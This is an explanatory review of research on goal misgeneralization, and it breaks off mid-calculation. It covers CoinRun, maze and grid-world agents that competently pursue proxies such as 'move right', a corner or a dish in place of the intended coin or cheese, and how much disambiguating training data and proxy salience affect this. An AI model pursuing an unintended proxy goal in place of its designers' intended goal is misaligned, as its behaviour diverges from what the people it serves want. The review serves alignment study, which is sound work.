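# How the ease of detecting a proxy changes the amount of disambiguating training data needed

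## What is disambiguating data, and what makes a proxy easier to learn than the goal?

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, dodges enemies and earns a reward for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play a version in which the coin was always at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the network generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging enemies as well as before.

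During training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned exactly the same reward, and the agent learned to get to the right-hand end, which was not the goal its designers intended. The obvious remedy is to add some levels where the coin is elsewhere. Researchers have used game-playing agents, language models and image classifiers to study how many such examples training needs, and whether that number rises when the unintended goal is easier for a network to learn than the intended one.

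The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the system to pursue, here the coin. A *proxy* is something that coincides with the intended goal in most of the training data but differs from it later, here the right-hand end of the level. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy in new situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses the coin experiment as its example, distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where developers give the system a flawed goal.

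Goal misgeneralization also requires competence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of ability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot just as skilfully and was penalized repeatedly. Only the second failure counts as goal misgeneralization. Under their definition, the system's behaviour on new inputs must solve some other task well, and the system must be able to do the intended task with a little tuning. The network doesn't need to contain a represented goal or a desire.

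### Ambiguous and disambiguating data

A training example or level is *ambiguous* when following the proxy gets as much reward as following the intended goal, and *disambiguating* when following the proxy gets less. The *disambiguating fraction*, α, is the share of training data that is disambiguating; in the CoinRun experiment above, it was zero. The *threshold fraction* is the smallest α at which a training setup produces the intended behaviour. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, while three grid-world games from 2025 needed roughly 1% to 10%.

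Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, gave the distinction a formal version. A policy, π, is a rule that fixes how the agent acts in each state. Let V(π, θ) be the total reward that π can expect on level θ under the intended goal, with later rewards counting for less, and let P(π, θ) be the same quantity under the proxy. Level θ is ambiguous if:

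> every π that maximizes P(π, θ) also maximizes V(π, θ).

A policy that follows the proxy perfectly loses no reward on such a level, so training on it cannot push the policy away from the proxy. A level is disambiguating with margin C if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best achievable V. Every level belongs to one class or the other when C is zero. A larger C leaves some levels in neither class, because a policy that is optimal for the proxy can lose some reward there but never more than C.

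Their simplest example is a mouse in a maze that earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, with "go to the top-left corner" as the proxy. A level is ambiguous if the cheese is in the corner and usually disambiguating if it is anywhere else, because a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there then earns no reward. But if walls block off the cheese, no policy earns any reward, so all policies tie and the level is ambiguous wherever the cheese is. If walls block off the corner instead, all policies tie under the proxy, including one that reaches the cheese and one that wanders. Some proxy-optimal policies then earn the reward and others don't, which is why the formal term is "possibly" distinguishing.

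These odd cases slightly distort the reported numbers. The program that generated the disambiguating mazes put the cheese out of reach in around 7% of them, so a nominal α of 10% is actually a little over 9%.

The definition deliberately covers only whether agents that follow the proxy do well on the intended goal, not the reverse. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a stricter condition, "goal-environment ambiguity", under which both goals must have the same set of optimal policies on every training environment. A maze with the cheese walled off and the corner open meets the first condition but not the second, because every policy is optimal for the cheese goal but only the shortest route is optimal for the corner goal. Under the stricter condition, if training may return any capable agent that is optimal on the training environments, and the proxy diverges badly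 from the intended goal in some other environment, then training may return an agent that misgeneralizes there.

Neither definition depends on whether the training data contain information that could, in principle, separate the two goals. In a game by Shah and colleagues, an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points themselves. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always around, so shields were nearly always worth having. The agent did eat some apples, so the training data contained evidence that apples earned points and shields did not. But a policy that overvalued shields still scored well in training, and in episodes of 200 steps the agent kept collecting them after most of the monsters were gone.

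### Why rare conflicts give a weak signal

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state at each step, such as the current frame of a game, takes an action, and occasionally receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely, but nobody shows the agent the right action. If the coin sits on a ledge and the agent runs past it to the end wall, the agent receives zero reward, which gives it no information about the ledge. The agent gets evidence that the coin is rewarded only if it touches the coin, perhaps by accident.

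In supervised learning, each training example comes with a label giving the right answer. A loss function measures how far the network's guess is from the label, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. Whenever a proxy and the goal give different answers on a training example, the label shows which is right. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that relies on texture and so might confuse a hairless cat with an elephant. A labelled photograph of such a cat is direct evidence against the texture rule.

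In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), Lovering, Jha and colleagues sorted sentences by whether they contained a target feature, which determines the label, and a spurious feature, which only tends to accompany the target. Sentences with both features or neither are ambiguous. The supervised counterpart of α is their "s-only rate", the share of training examples that contain the spurious feature without the target. They varied this rate but left target-only examples out of training, arguing that real datasets tend to contain spurious features on their own. Moving the coin in CoinRun produces both kinds of example at once, an end wall without a coin and a coin without an end wall, so the same α may not provide the same evidence in the two settings.

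What the two kinds of learning share is that training optimizes an average. For a policy in a game:

> V(training) = (1 − α) × V(ambiguous levels) + α × V(disambiguating levels)

If no policy can earn a reward of more than 1 on any level, an agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the ambiguous levels and at most α on average from the disambiguating ones, where α is their share of the training data. When α = 1%, it loses at most 0.01. An agent that pursues the right goal but falls into a pit on one level in twenty loses about five times as much. For a long stretch of training, an agent can therefore gain more by jumping better than by learning the right goal.

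Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general form of this. Suppose training stops at some policy within ε of the best average reward. If α is at most ε, training might stop at a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than β × C short there on the intended goal. Here β is the share of disambiguating levels in deployment, and C is the margin defined above. Longer training should shrink ε, and therefore the range of unsafe α.

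The theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible but not how likely it is, and its proof deliberately leaves out the network's inductive biases. The condition α ≤ ε is therefore the same for an obvious proxy and an obscure one. If an easier proxy raises the threshold fraction, it must do so through the training process, either by affecting which of several near-optimal policies training reaches or by slowing the approach to the best one. Shah and colleagues likewise note that a learning system's choice between two functions that both score well on the training data but differ on new data depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial weights.

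### Predictivity, salience and simplicity

A proxy can be "easier" than the intended goal in several ways, which the literature often doesn't distinguish. *Predictivity* is how often a feature agrees with the correct label or goal in the training data. *Salience* is how easily a given network detects the feature in its input. *Simplicity* is how simple the rule is for turning the detected feature into the right output or action.

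"Move right" does well on all three. In the original training levels its predictivity was perfect, but so was the coin's, so predictivity alone favored neither. "Move right" is more salient because the direction is the same in every frame, whereas the network has to find the small coin in each one. The rule is also very simple. Going to a coin that might be anywhere requires comparing its position with the character's and choosing a direction, while moving right requires neither step.

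The case also shows how hard it can be to tell which proxy an agent has learned. "Move to the end wall" would explain the behaviour equally well, and a wall is large and visible. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. Apparently the part that chose actions had learned to move in a direction, while the critic had learned to value a place. The wall's visibility could therefore help explain the critic's values, but not the agent's behaviour.

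Adding disambiguating data is the same as lowering the proxy's predictivity, at least when a policy that follows the proxy gets no reward wherever the proxy and the goal conflict. For example, if the coin is at the right-hand end in 98% of levels and elsewhere in 2%, the proxy's predictivity is 98% and α is about 2%. How much disambiguating data training needs at a given level of salience is still an open question.

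Langosco and colleagues mention that a proxy may also be denser than the intended goal, meaning that the agent can achieve it more often. In their Keys and Chests game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests but needed keys to do so, and it learned to hoard keys. No one has shown that the keys were easier to see than the chests, so this result is a good example of a proxy that is easier to learn but provides little evidence about salience.

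Hermann and colleagues separated predictivity from the other qualities most carefully. They call the second quality availability, and they built artificial datasets in which they could set it and predictivity independently. Each input mixes two hidden features. Predictivity is the probability that a feature's sign matches the label. Availability depends on amplification and nesting. Amplification makes a feature larger or repeats it across the input, while nesting passes it through layers of nonlinear transformation that a network must undo. They showed that a network sometimes prefers the more available feature even when it is less predictive. However, their definition of availability covers how easily a model can "extract and leverage" a feature, so it includes some of what simplicity covers as well as salience.

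Outside such artificial data, the qualities tend to move together. Hermann and colleagues point out that an earlier theoretical measure, feature "strength", mixes predictivity with availability. Similarly, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut label rose as its correlation with the true label rose. A researcher who measures salience on the training data after changing α may therefore find that salience has changed too.

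### The threshold as a curve

Let r be the salience of the proxy relative to that of the intended goal, and let α*(r) be the threshold fraction of conflict cases. The central question is how α*(r) changes with r. Lovering and colleagues hypothesized that it rises. In their terms, a target feature needs less evidence when it is easier to extract relative to the spurious one, and they measured ease by the number of bits a probe needs to read a feature from the network. If the curve rises gently, a fixed few per cent of conflict cases would be enough for most proxies. If it rises steeply, a fraction that works for one proxy could fail badly for another, and a designer who did not know which proxies were salient could not tell in advance whether a given fraction would suffice.

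There may be no single curve relating a proxy's salience to the amount of disambiguating data needed, because that amount also depends on the network, the length of training, the random seed and the score at which the experimenter counts the behaviour as intended. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the broader problem of predicting an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from its whole training pipeline, with over 100 pipelines and more than 250 test environments for each. The curve covers one factor in that prediction, and is useful only if salience has an effect of its own when the other factors are held fixed.

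A clean test must therefore change salience alone. The proxy must agree with the goal equally often in each condition, the rule from feature to action must be equally simple, and the task, network and training budget must stay the same. The experimenter then sweeps α at each level of salience and looks for the point where behaviour changes. Salience must also be measured independently of the outcome. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because the only evidence that the proxy was salient is that the network used it.

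Small details of a test can distort its result. In another maze game by Langosco and colleagues, agents that had learned to seek a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that shrinking the picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent saw it made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The agents' apparent preference for colour may therefore have come partly from the line being invisible more often. The two yellows were also slightly different shades. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects in pure colours, fixed the maze at 5 × 5 squares, and removed dead ends so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other.

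An agent walking to a line stepped on an invisible second object by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object in 80% of trials as full preference. They trained 100 agents per experiment because changing only the random seed could change which object an agent preferred. Someone estimating a threshold from two or three runs could easily mistake that variation for an effect of salience.

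Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest to cleanly manipulating a proxy's prominence in a game. In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse earns reward for reaching the cheese, and the proxy is a dish that usually sits on the same square. The network's input is a stack of on/off grids: one marks the walls, one the mouse, one the cheese, and D identical grids mark the dish. At D = 1 the cheese and the dish are equally prominent in the input. Raising D makes the dish more prominent without changing the maze, the reward, how often the two objects coincide, or the rule "walk to the marked square". This is the repetition form of what Hermann and colleagues call amplification. The extra grids also add some weights to the network's first layer, but this confound is minor compared with those in the line-and-gem game.

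## Do reinforcement learning agents find colour or shape easier, and why do the experiments disagree?

In CoinRun the proxy was a direction and the intended goal was an object, so the two differed in many ways besides salience. In the yellow-line maze game of Langosco and colleagues, the competing features were the colour and shape of the same object. Each training maze was new and had the diagonal line in a random place, so colour and shape identified the goal equally well and position didn't help. The agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, so it could match the colour or the shape but not both.

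The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 test runs, excluding runs in which it could reach the gem only through the line. Langosco and colleagues concluded that it had generalized by colour. This counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines rather than yellow things, because "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" earned identical reward throughout training. The equal reward helps in studying salience, since neither feature predicted reward better than the other.

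A natural explanation for the result is that colour is present in the input directly, as numbers, whereas a network has to work out shape from how coloured pixels are arranged. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to examine this explanation and arrived at a more specific one.

### Which colour channel the agent uses

They began with the shrunken picture, which hid many of the lines. The largest mazes in the original game have 25 × 25 squares, each of which shrinks to a patch two or three pixels on a side. An object that survives the shrinking occupies one to four coloured pixels, and a single pixel can show its colour but not its shape.

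Invisibility alone can't explain the 89%, though. In the largest mazes, the line vanished in about half of the levels and the gem in about a fifth. If the two vanished independently, an agent that went straight to whichever object was visible, and had no preference otherwise, would reach the gem first about 65% of the time. In the simplified 5 × 5 maze, both objects were always visible, and the first agent that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

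The small maze also cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to about 40 GPU minutes, so the researchers could train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Each agent trained for 10 million steps and then played the same 1,000 unseen levels. To check that an agent was still competent, the researchers measured how many steps it took to reach an object. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average, and a randomly moving one took about 96.

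When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference but were just as competent. When the researchers made the line green in the test, many agents preferred the line, although others still went for the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their competence. A general preference for colour over shape doesn't predict this pattern, because red, green and blue are all wrong colours for an agent that has learned to seek yellow.

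The input's encoding offers an explanation. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green grids and zero in the blue grid, so an agent can find the yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, for the same reward. A network that relies on the green grid detects a yellow gem but not a red line, so it goes to the gem. A network that relies on the red grid likewise goes to the gem over a green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that which grid the network relies on is arbitrary, and that this accounts for most of the apparent preference for colour over shape.

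Brightness in the green grid cannot by itself explain why agents chose a green line over a yellow gem, because the two are equally bright there. Those agents must have used something else as well, probably shape.

It also doesn't explain by itself why the red line fared worse than the green one. The researchers suspected the background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the three grids. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the red and green lines became much more alike. On grey backgrounds the difference disappeared, but the agents lost more of their competence. When the black-background agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as expected if they had learned to use both grids.

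If the channel account is right, an agent's choice in one test should predict its choice in another. An agent that prefers the green line to the red line probably relies on the green grid, so it should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a straight line to the two preferences across agents and got an R² of 0.56, meaning that the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. They had expected a closer fit. One agent, Agent-8894, preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned the shape and, more weakly, the colour green.

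The researchers' hardest result to explain came from 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. A pure red line appears only in the red channel of the input, so the agents had no choice of channel to rely on, and the researchers expected no misgeneralization. But when tested with a yellow line and a red gem, about half of the agents pursued the gem, even though both objects are equally bright in the red channel and the line has the right shape. Some networks may have learned that the goal contains no green, but the researchers left the result unexplained.

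### What changes when only the random seed changes

The random seed sets the network's initial weights and training levels. To look for rare outcomes, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour grids (red, green and blue), which gives a network more ways to detect the same goal. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects.

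All 512 agents had the same task, network and training procedure, but their preferences differed. Only one, Agent-439, was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 strongly favoured purple lines and did worse than random movement when both lines appeared in only one grid. Two other agents had no preference for the white line over a yellow one and seemed to ignore the blue grid.

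If a behaviour occurs in one agent out of 512, a researcher who trains 100 agents has about an 18% chance of seeing it. This variation between agents also affects claims about salience, because the feature that is easiest on average in a given setup may not be the one a particular agent learns.

Some apparent preferences may not involve detecting an object. When both objects were invisible, a few agents still finished in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random agent, so they must have had some way of searching the maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents in the original game could have learned a rule such as following the left wall, which would help whenever the line was not visible in the image.

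### A larger set of mazes in which shape came first

Maze experiments from 2026 suggested the opposite. Researchers trained 298 agents in 8 × 8 mazes. The goal objects in training were black, red or blue, and each was a cross, a plus, a diamond or a ring. The tests added green and two more shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, and each agent was tested on all 276 possible pairs of the resulting 24 objects. The simplest agents trained on one goal, such as a red cross, with no other object in the maze.

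In that situation an agent could earn full reward by going to anything that isn't a wall. The agents didn't learn a rule that general, since on average they left most of the test objects alone. They had learned something about the particular goal, and the tests show which feature it was.

The researchers summarized each agent's choices by giving every object an Elo score, using the rating system from chess. A 400-point lead over another object corresponds to ten-to-one odds that the agent will choose it. The option of choosing neither object has a score of zero, so an object scores above zero only if the agent tends to go to it rather than to nothing. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted its preference in nearly 90% of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties. The *marginalized* score for a feature such as "red" is the average score of all the objects that have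 it.

They then compared these scores across the agents trained on a single goal without distractors. Shape tended to drive generalization more strongly than colour. The cross was the most salient feature and black was the least, and agents trained on black goals generalized by shape. The maze walls were also black, so an agent that headed for black things would have headed for walls as well.

Preferences varied considerably around the average. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The predictive model that the researchers fitted to all 298 agents also ranks red and blue above the diamond but below the cross, the plus and the ring. In these results, shape was therefore not consistently easier than colour.

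An agent's earlier training also affected what it preferred. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Its second stage had contained neither, so going after them had never reduced its reward. Another agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross. Its preference for red became stronger, and it valued crosses, the most salient shape in the set, much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It could already find the new goal by its colour, so it had little to gain from learning the shape.

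### Where the disagreement comes from

The three sets of experiments differ in nearly everything that could affect salience.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | The 2026 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares per side | 3 to 25 | 5 | 8 |
| Pixels per side of a square | 2 to 3 in the largest mazes | about 13 | 16 |
| Colour of the training goal | yellow (two channels) | yellow, red or white (one to three channels) | red or blue (one channel), or black (none) |
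| Shape of the training goal | diagonal line | diagonal line | cross, plus, diamond or ring |
| Agents | several seeds | 100 per condition, 512 in one | 298, with one seed each |
| Usual choice | colour | depended on channel and seed | shape, on average |

Resolution probably explains part of the original result, because an object's colour is much easier to detect than its shape when the object is only a few pixels. But resolution explains little of the difference between the two later studies, because an object in the 5 × 5 maze had nearly as many pixels as one in the 2026 mazes.

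Colour encoding is a better candidate explanation for the disagreement. Yellow uses two channels, and the red line in the original test shared one of them. The test therefore compared a full colour match with a half match, and the result depended on which of the two channels the network used. In the 2026 mazes, red, green and blue each had their own channel, which removes this ambiguity but also means that the two studies measured the salience of different things under the name "colour".

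The shapes differ just as much. The original game compared a thin diagonal line with a solid gem, and the line vanished from the picture more than twice as often as the gem. The 2026 goals were compact symbols on a 16 × 16 patch, and the network found the cross much easier than the diamond. The 2026 researchers would have reported that colour comes first if they had trained only on red diamonds, and that shape comes first if they had trained only on red crosses.

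The networks also differ, though all are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture. Langosco and colleagues and Ramanauskas and Şimşek used one with residual connections, which let information skip layers. The 2026 agents used a plainer one, whose first filters cover 8 × 8 pixels. A unit in its second layer takes in 20 × 20 pixels, more than a whole object, so the network has the information to tell shapes apart early on. The 2026 researchers attribute the agents' preference for shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks. That can't be the full explanation, because most of the earlier agents chose the yellow gem, and they used convolutional networks too. None of the three studies changed the network while keeping the pictures the same, so nobody knows how much the architecture contributes.

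The 2026 design is particularly weak because it uses only one seed per goal. Three colours and four shapes give twelve possible goals, so among the simplest agents the average for a colour rests on at most four agents, and the average for a shape on at most three. The researchers argue that their many combinations of goals partly make up for this, and the model fitted to all 298 agents supports their conclusion that the cross is by far the strongest feature. The contrast between the red-cross agent and the red-diamond agent is less secure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents with identical training can have opposite preferences, so one agent of each kind isn't enough to show that the shape made the difference.

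### What "salient" can mean here

Whether colour or shape is more salient depends on the combination of input encoding and network, so these results rule out the idea that either feature is easier for learning systems in general. Salience is also a tendency across training runs, and individual agents can differ. The red-diamond agent that went on to train on a red cross shows that salience also depends on what the network had already learned.

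The proxy a network detects most easily need not be the one a person finds most conspicuous. A person can plainly tell a red line from a yellow one, but a network that relies on the red grid gets the same signal from both. In the largest mazes, the network's input often contained no line, although people who looked at the original game at full size would have seen one in every maze. A designer who judges by eye which proxy is more obvious could easily be wrong.

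Salience still has some value as an explanation. The cross stood out in the 2026 mazes across many combinations of goals, and colour channels predicted more than half of the variation between agents in the black-background test. Both findings concern the network's input, which an experimenter can inspect and change. But they are too narrow to apply to another game or network without new measurements.

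### Preferences, and data that separate the features

Most of this evidence measures what an agent prefers after training on entirely ambiguous data, where the disambiguating fraction, α, is zero. This includes the yellow-line experiment, all the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained, and the 2026 agents that trained on a single goal without distractors. These agents' choices show which feature the training favoured when nothing in the data opposed it, but not how much opposing data would have changed the outcome. A strong preference might disappear after a handful of counterexamples or survive thousands.

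Langosco and colleagues did vary the disambiguating data in their coin and cheese games, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed a chosen fraction of disambiguating levels into training. In both, the proxy was mainly a place or a direction, not a colour or a shape.

The 2026 experiments come closest to doing this for colour and shape, because some agents trained with a *distractor*, a second object in the maze that was not the goal. Whether a distractor separates the two features depends on what it shares with the goal. Suppose the goal is a red cross. If the distractor is a blue ring, an agent that seeks red and an agent that seeks crosses both reach the goal every time, so the mazes don't distinguish colour from shape. If the distractor is a red ring, an agent that seeks red can't tell the two objects apart and will often choose the wrong one, while an agent that seeks crosses still succeeds.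 If the designer wants crosses and "red" is the proxy, every such maze is disambiguating. A blue cross would instead favour the agent that seeks red.

The researchers' predictive model treats the agent as choosing between the goal, the distractor and neither, and only the goal earns reward. Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red ring, and the agent reaches each 45% of the time and neither 10% of the time. Leaving aside differences in salience, the model's training update then raises the value of "cross" in proportion to 0.55, the share of attempts that missed the goal. It lowers the value of "ring" in proportion to 0.45. Red gains from the goal and loses from the distractor, for a net gain of 0.10. As the agent learns to reach one of the objects every time, red's net gain shrinks to zero, while "cross" keeps gaining as long as the agent makes mistakes. If the distractor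 were a blue ring, red and cross would both gain 0.55, and training would not separate them.

The evidence that real agents learn this way is indirect. The researchers fitted the model only to agents trained without distractors, then used it to predict the choices of agents trained with them. Its average error was 0.154 on a measure of the gap between predicted and observed choices, compared with 0.366 for a guess that every outcome is equally likely. So distractors had roughly the effect one would expect if training rewarded the goal's features and penalized the distractor's. But the error is averaged over many kinds of distractor, not just those that shared exactly one feature with the goal.

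The design also can't yield a threshold fraction, because each training stage either has a distractor throughout or has none. A sweep of α would put the red ring into, say, 1%, 3% or 10% of the mazes, first with a red cross as the goal and then with a red diamond. If salience raises the amount of data needed, agents should need more of these mazes to learn to seek the diamond than the cross, because red competes with a weaker shape.

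## How much disambiguating data do reinforcement learning agents need, and does an easier proxy raise it?

Most of the game experiments that vary α have used a place or a direction as the proxy and an object as the intended goal. A fixed place, like the direction in "move right", is an easy proxy because the agent can pursue it without recognizing any object. If the cheese is always in the same corner of a maze, the agent still has to find a way through new walls in each level, but it never has to locate the cheese in the image.

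### A coin in a random place

After finding that CoinRun agents ignored the coin, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin in a random accessible place in 0 to 20% of levels. In the rest, the coin was at the right-hand end as before. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, so 2% is about 2,000 levels, which the agent played repeatedly.

The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately. An agent failed in ability if it died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end of the level, which they measured on levels like those used in training. An agent misgeneralized if it missed the coin but still reached the end, which they measured on levels with the coin in a random place. Without separate counts, an agent that had become worse at jumping could be mistaken for one that had learned the wrong goal.

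An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible and used that agent's failure rate as a baseline. Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of a level failed less often than this baseline. They had apparently learned something about the coin from the ambiguous levels, though not enough to make them go after it. But the critic's estimates of future reward, over 950 images from different stages of the levels, were about the same with a coin in view as without one.

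When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents misgeneralized much less, and larger shares helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralization, which is slightly stronger than the original finding of a great improvement. The exact threshold is unknown because nobody tried a share between zero and 2%, and a smaller one might have worked nearly as well. The share of levels that disambiguated was also a little below the nominal share, because an agent that always ran right would hit some of the randomly placed coins anyway.

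### Cheese near a corner

The second experiment varied how far the goal could be from the proxy, rather than how often the two differed. In this maze game, agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16, and tested them with the cheese anywhere in the maze.

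Agents did better on the test as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the proxy had become unreliable long before then.

If a region of size 4 is a four-by-four square of cells, and the cheese is equally likely to be in any of them, then it is in the corner cell in only about 6% of levels. The other 94% of levels disambiguate the cheese from the proxy "go to the corner cell and stay there", which is far more than the 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun.

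The agent can fit this evidence with a looser proxy, such as "go to the upper right area and look around". That rule finds the cheese in nearly every training level but fails in the test, so almost none of the training levels distinguish it from the intended goal. A value of α therefore only makes sense for a particular proxy. Data that rule out one proxy may still be consistent with a slightly more complicated one, which a network can learn instead of the intended goal.

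### Three grid worlds and a wider range of fractions

The 2025 study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues covered much smaller fractions. They built three games on a 13 × 13 grid in which each cell has a 25% chance of being a wall, and episodes last at most 128 steps. The network receives on/off grids marking the walls, the mouse and the objects, so it doesn't have to interpret colours or pixels.

For each game, the researchers wrote one program that generates ambiguous levels and another that generates mostly disambiguating ones. Each training level came from the second program with probability α and otherwise from the first. They used values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1, plus 0 and 1 for comparison. Domain randomization, the ordinary training method, drew new levels from this fixed mixture throughout training. They then tested each agent on 256 levels from the second program.

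| | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | reach the cheese | reach the cheese | open chests |
| Proxy | go to the top-left corner | go to the dish | collect keys |
| Ambiguous levels | cheese in the corner | cheese on the dish | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Disambiguating levels | cheese anywhere | cheese and dish placed separately | 10 keys, 3 chests |
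| Early end of episode | mouse reaches the cheese | mouse reaches the cheese or the dish | mouse opens 3 chests |
| Training steps | 200 million | 200 million | 400 million |
| Random seeds | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Approximate threshold with ordinary training | 10% | 1% | 10% |

Below the threshold, agents scored poorly on the disambiguating levels but well on the ambiguous ones, so they had learned to play the game. They also did well on the disambiguating levels when the researchers scored them on the proxy instead. In Keys and Chests, where a proxy score is harder to define, the researchers counted the keys the mouse was carrying and found the same pattern.

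The change from unintended to intended behaviour is gradual. In Cheese in the Corner, researchers tested one trained agent per setting with the cheese in 122 different positions in the same maze, always from the same starting point. As α rose, the agent reached the cheese in more of these positions. Some agents had blind spots, isolated positions where they failed although they succeeded nearby. An agent can therefore have a good average score and still miss the cheese in particular positions.

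### Why the three thresholds don't rank the proxies

Besides the proxy, the games differ in several ways that affect the threshold, so we can't conclude that a corner is ten times as hard to unlearn as a dish.

The two environments differ in what their ambiguous levels teach. In Cheese on a Dish, the two objects can be together anywhere in the maze, so the agent learns to find its way to any square. The disambiguating levels only have to change which object it heads for. In Cheese in the Corner, the grid that marks the cheese is identical in every ambiguous level, and the agent always travels to the same square. It can therefore learn to read the cheese's position from that grid, and to reach the opposite side of the maze, only from the disambiguating levels. Some of the 10% may be needed to teach these skills rather than to overcome a preference for the corner.

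Another difference is how much reward an agent loses by following the proxy. Reaching a separate dish ends the episode, so the mouse gets nothing unless it crossed the cheese on the way. A mouse that reaches an empty corner can keep moving and may find the cheese before its 128 steps run out. A mouse that hoards keys can still open all three chests, only later. The games discount later rewards by 0.1% per step, so a 50-step detour reduces a chest's value by about 5%, and the mouse loses a whole chest only when it runs out of time.

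The theorem in the 2025 study shows that when α ≤ ε, training that stops within ε of the best average reward can stop at a policy that follows the proxy perfectly.

The proof uses the largest possible loss on each disambiguating level. Let L be the actual average loss there. The policy then falls only α × L below the best, and training can stop at it whenever:

> α × L ≤ ε

Suppose that training gets within 0.01 of the best average reward. If following the proxy loses all the reward on a disambiguating level (L = 1), the proxy policy survives up to α = 1%. If it loses a tenth of the reward, the policy survives up to α = 10%. Two proxies that a network detects equally easily could thus have thresholds ten times apart because following one loses more reward.

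The games also differ in the number of training steps and seeds, and the dish result rests on three seeds. Some of the disambiguating levels for Keys and Chests may not fully separate the proxy from the intended goal, because all the keys may happen to lie on a short route to the chests. The reported thresholds are rough, since the researchers identified them from where the test score drops and gave them to the nearest power of ten.

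CoinRun's 2% is also hard to compare with these figures, because its agents trained on a fixed set of 100,000 levels, while the grid-world agents saw new levels throughout training. If each of the 256 parallel copies of the grid-world game received a new level every 128 steps, an agent saw about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps, of which about 16,000 came from the disambiguating program at α = 1%. That would be eight times as many different disambiguating levels as CoinRun's 2,000, even though the fraction is half as large.

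### Writing the dish into more input grids

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a cleaner comparison within Cheese on a Dish. They varied D, the number of identical input grids that mark the dish, and always used a single grid to mark the cheese.

The main experiments used D = 6. The researchers repeated the dish to produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization, so the 1% threshold in the table depends on how heavily they emphasized the proxy.

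In the separate experiment, they trained agents with D set to 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24, each at disambiguating fractions of 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, with three seeds and 200 million steps per setting. With the dish in one grid, ordinary training was somewhat robust even at the small fractions. Adding more dish grids made training significantly more likely to produce an agent that followed the dish.

This is the most direct evidence from games that an easier proxy raises the amount of disambiguating data needed, because at each α little changed except how prominent the dish was in the input.

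A rough calculation suggests why repetition has this effect. In an ambiguous level, the cheese grid and the D dish grids contain exactly the same numbers. Each update to the network changes the weights attached to a grid according to the numbers in that grid and an error signal that all the grids share. The update therefore changes the first-layer weights for each of these grids equally. Of what the first layer learns about the combined object, the share attached to the dish is:

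> D / (D + 1)

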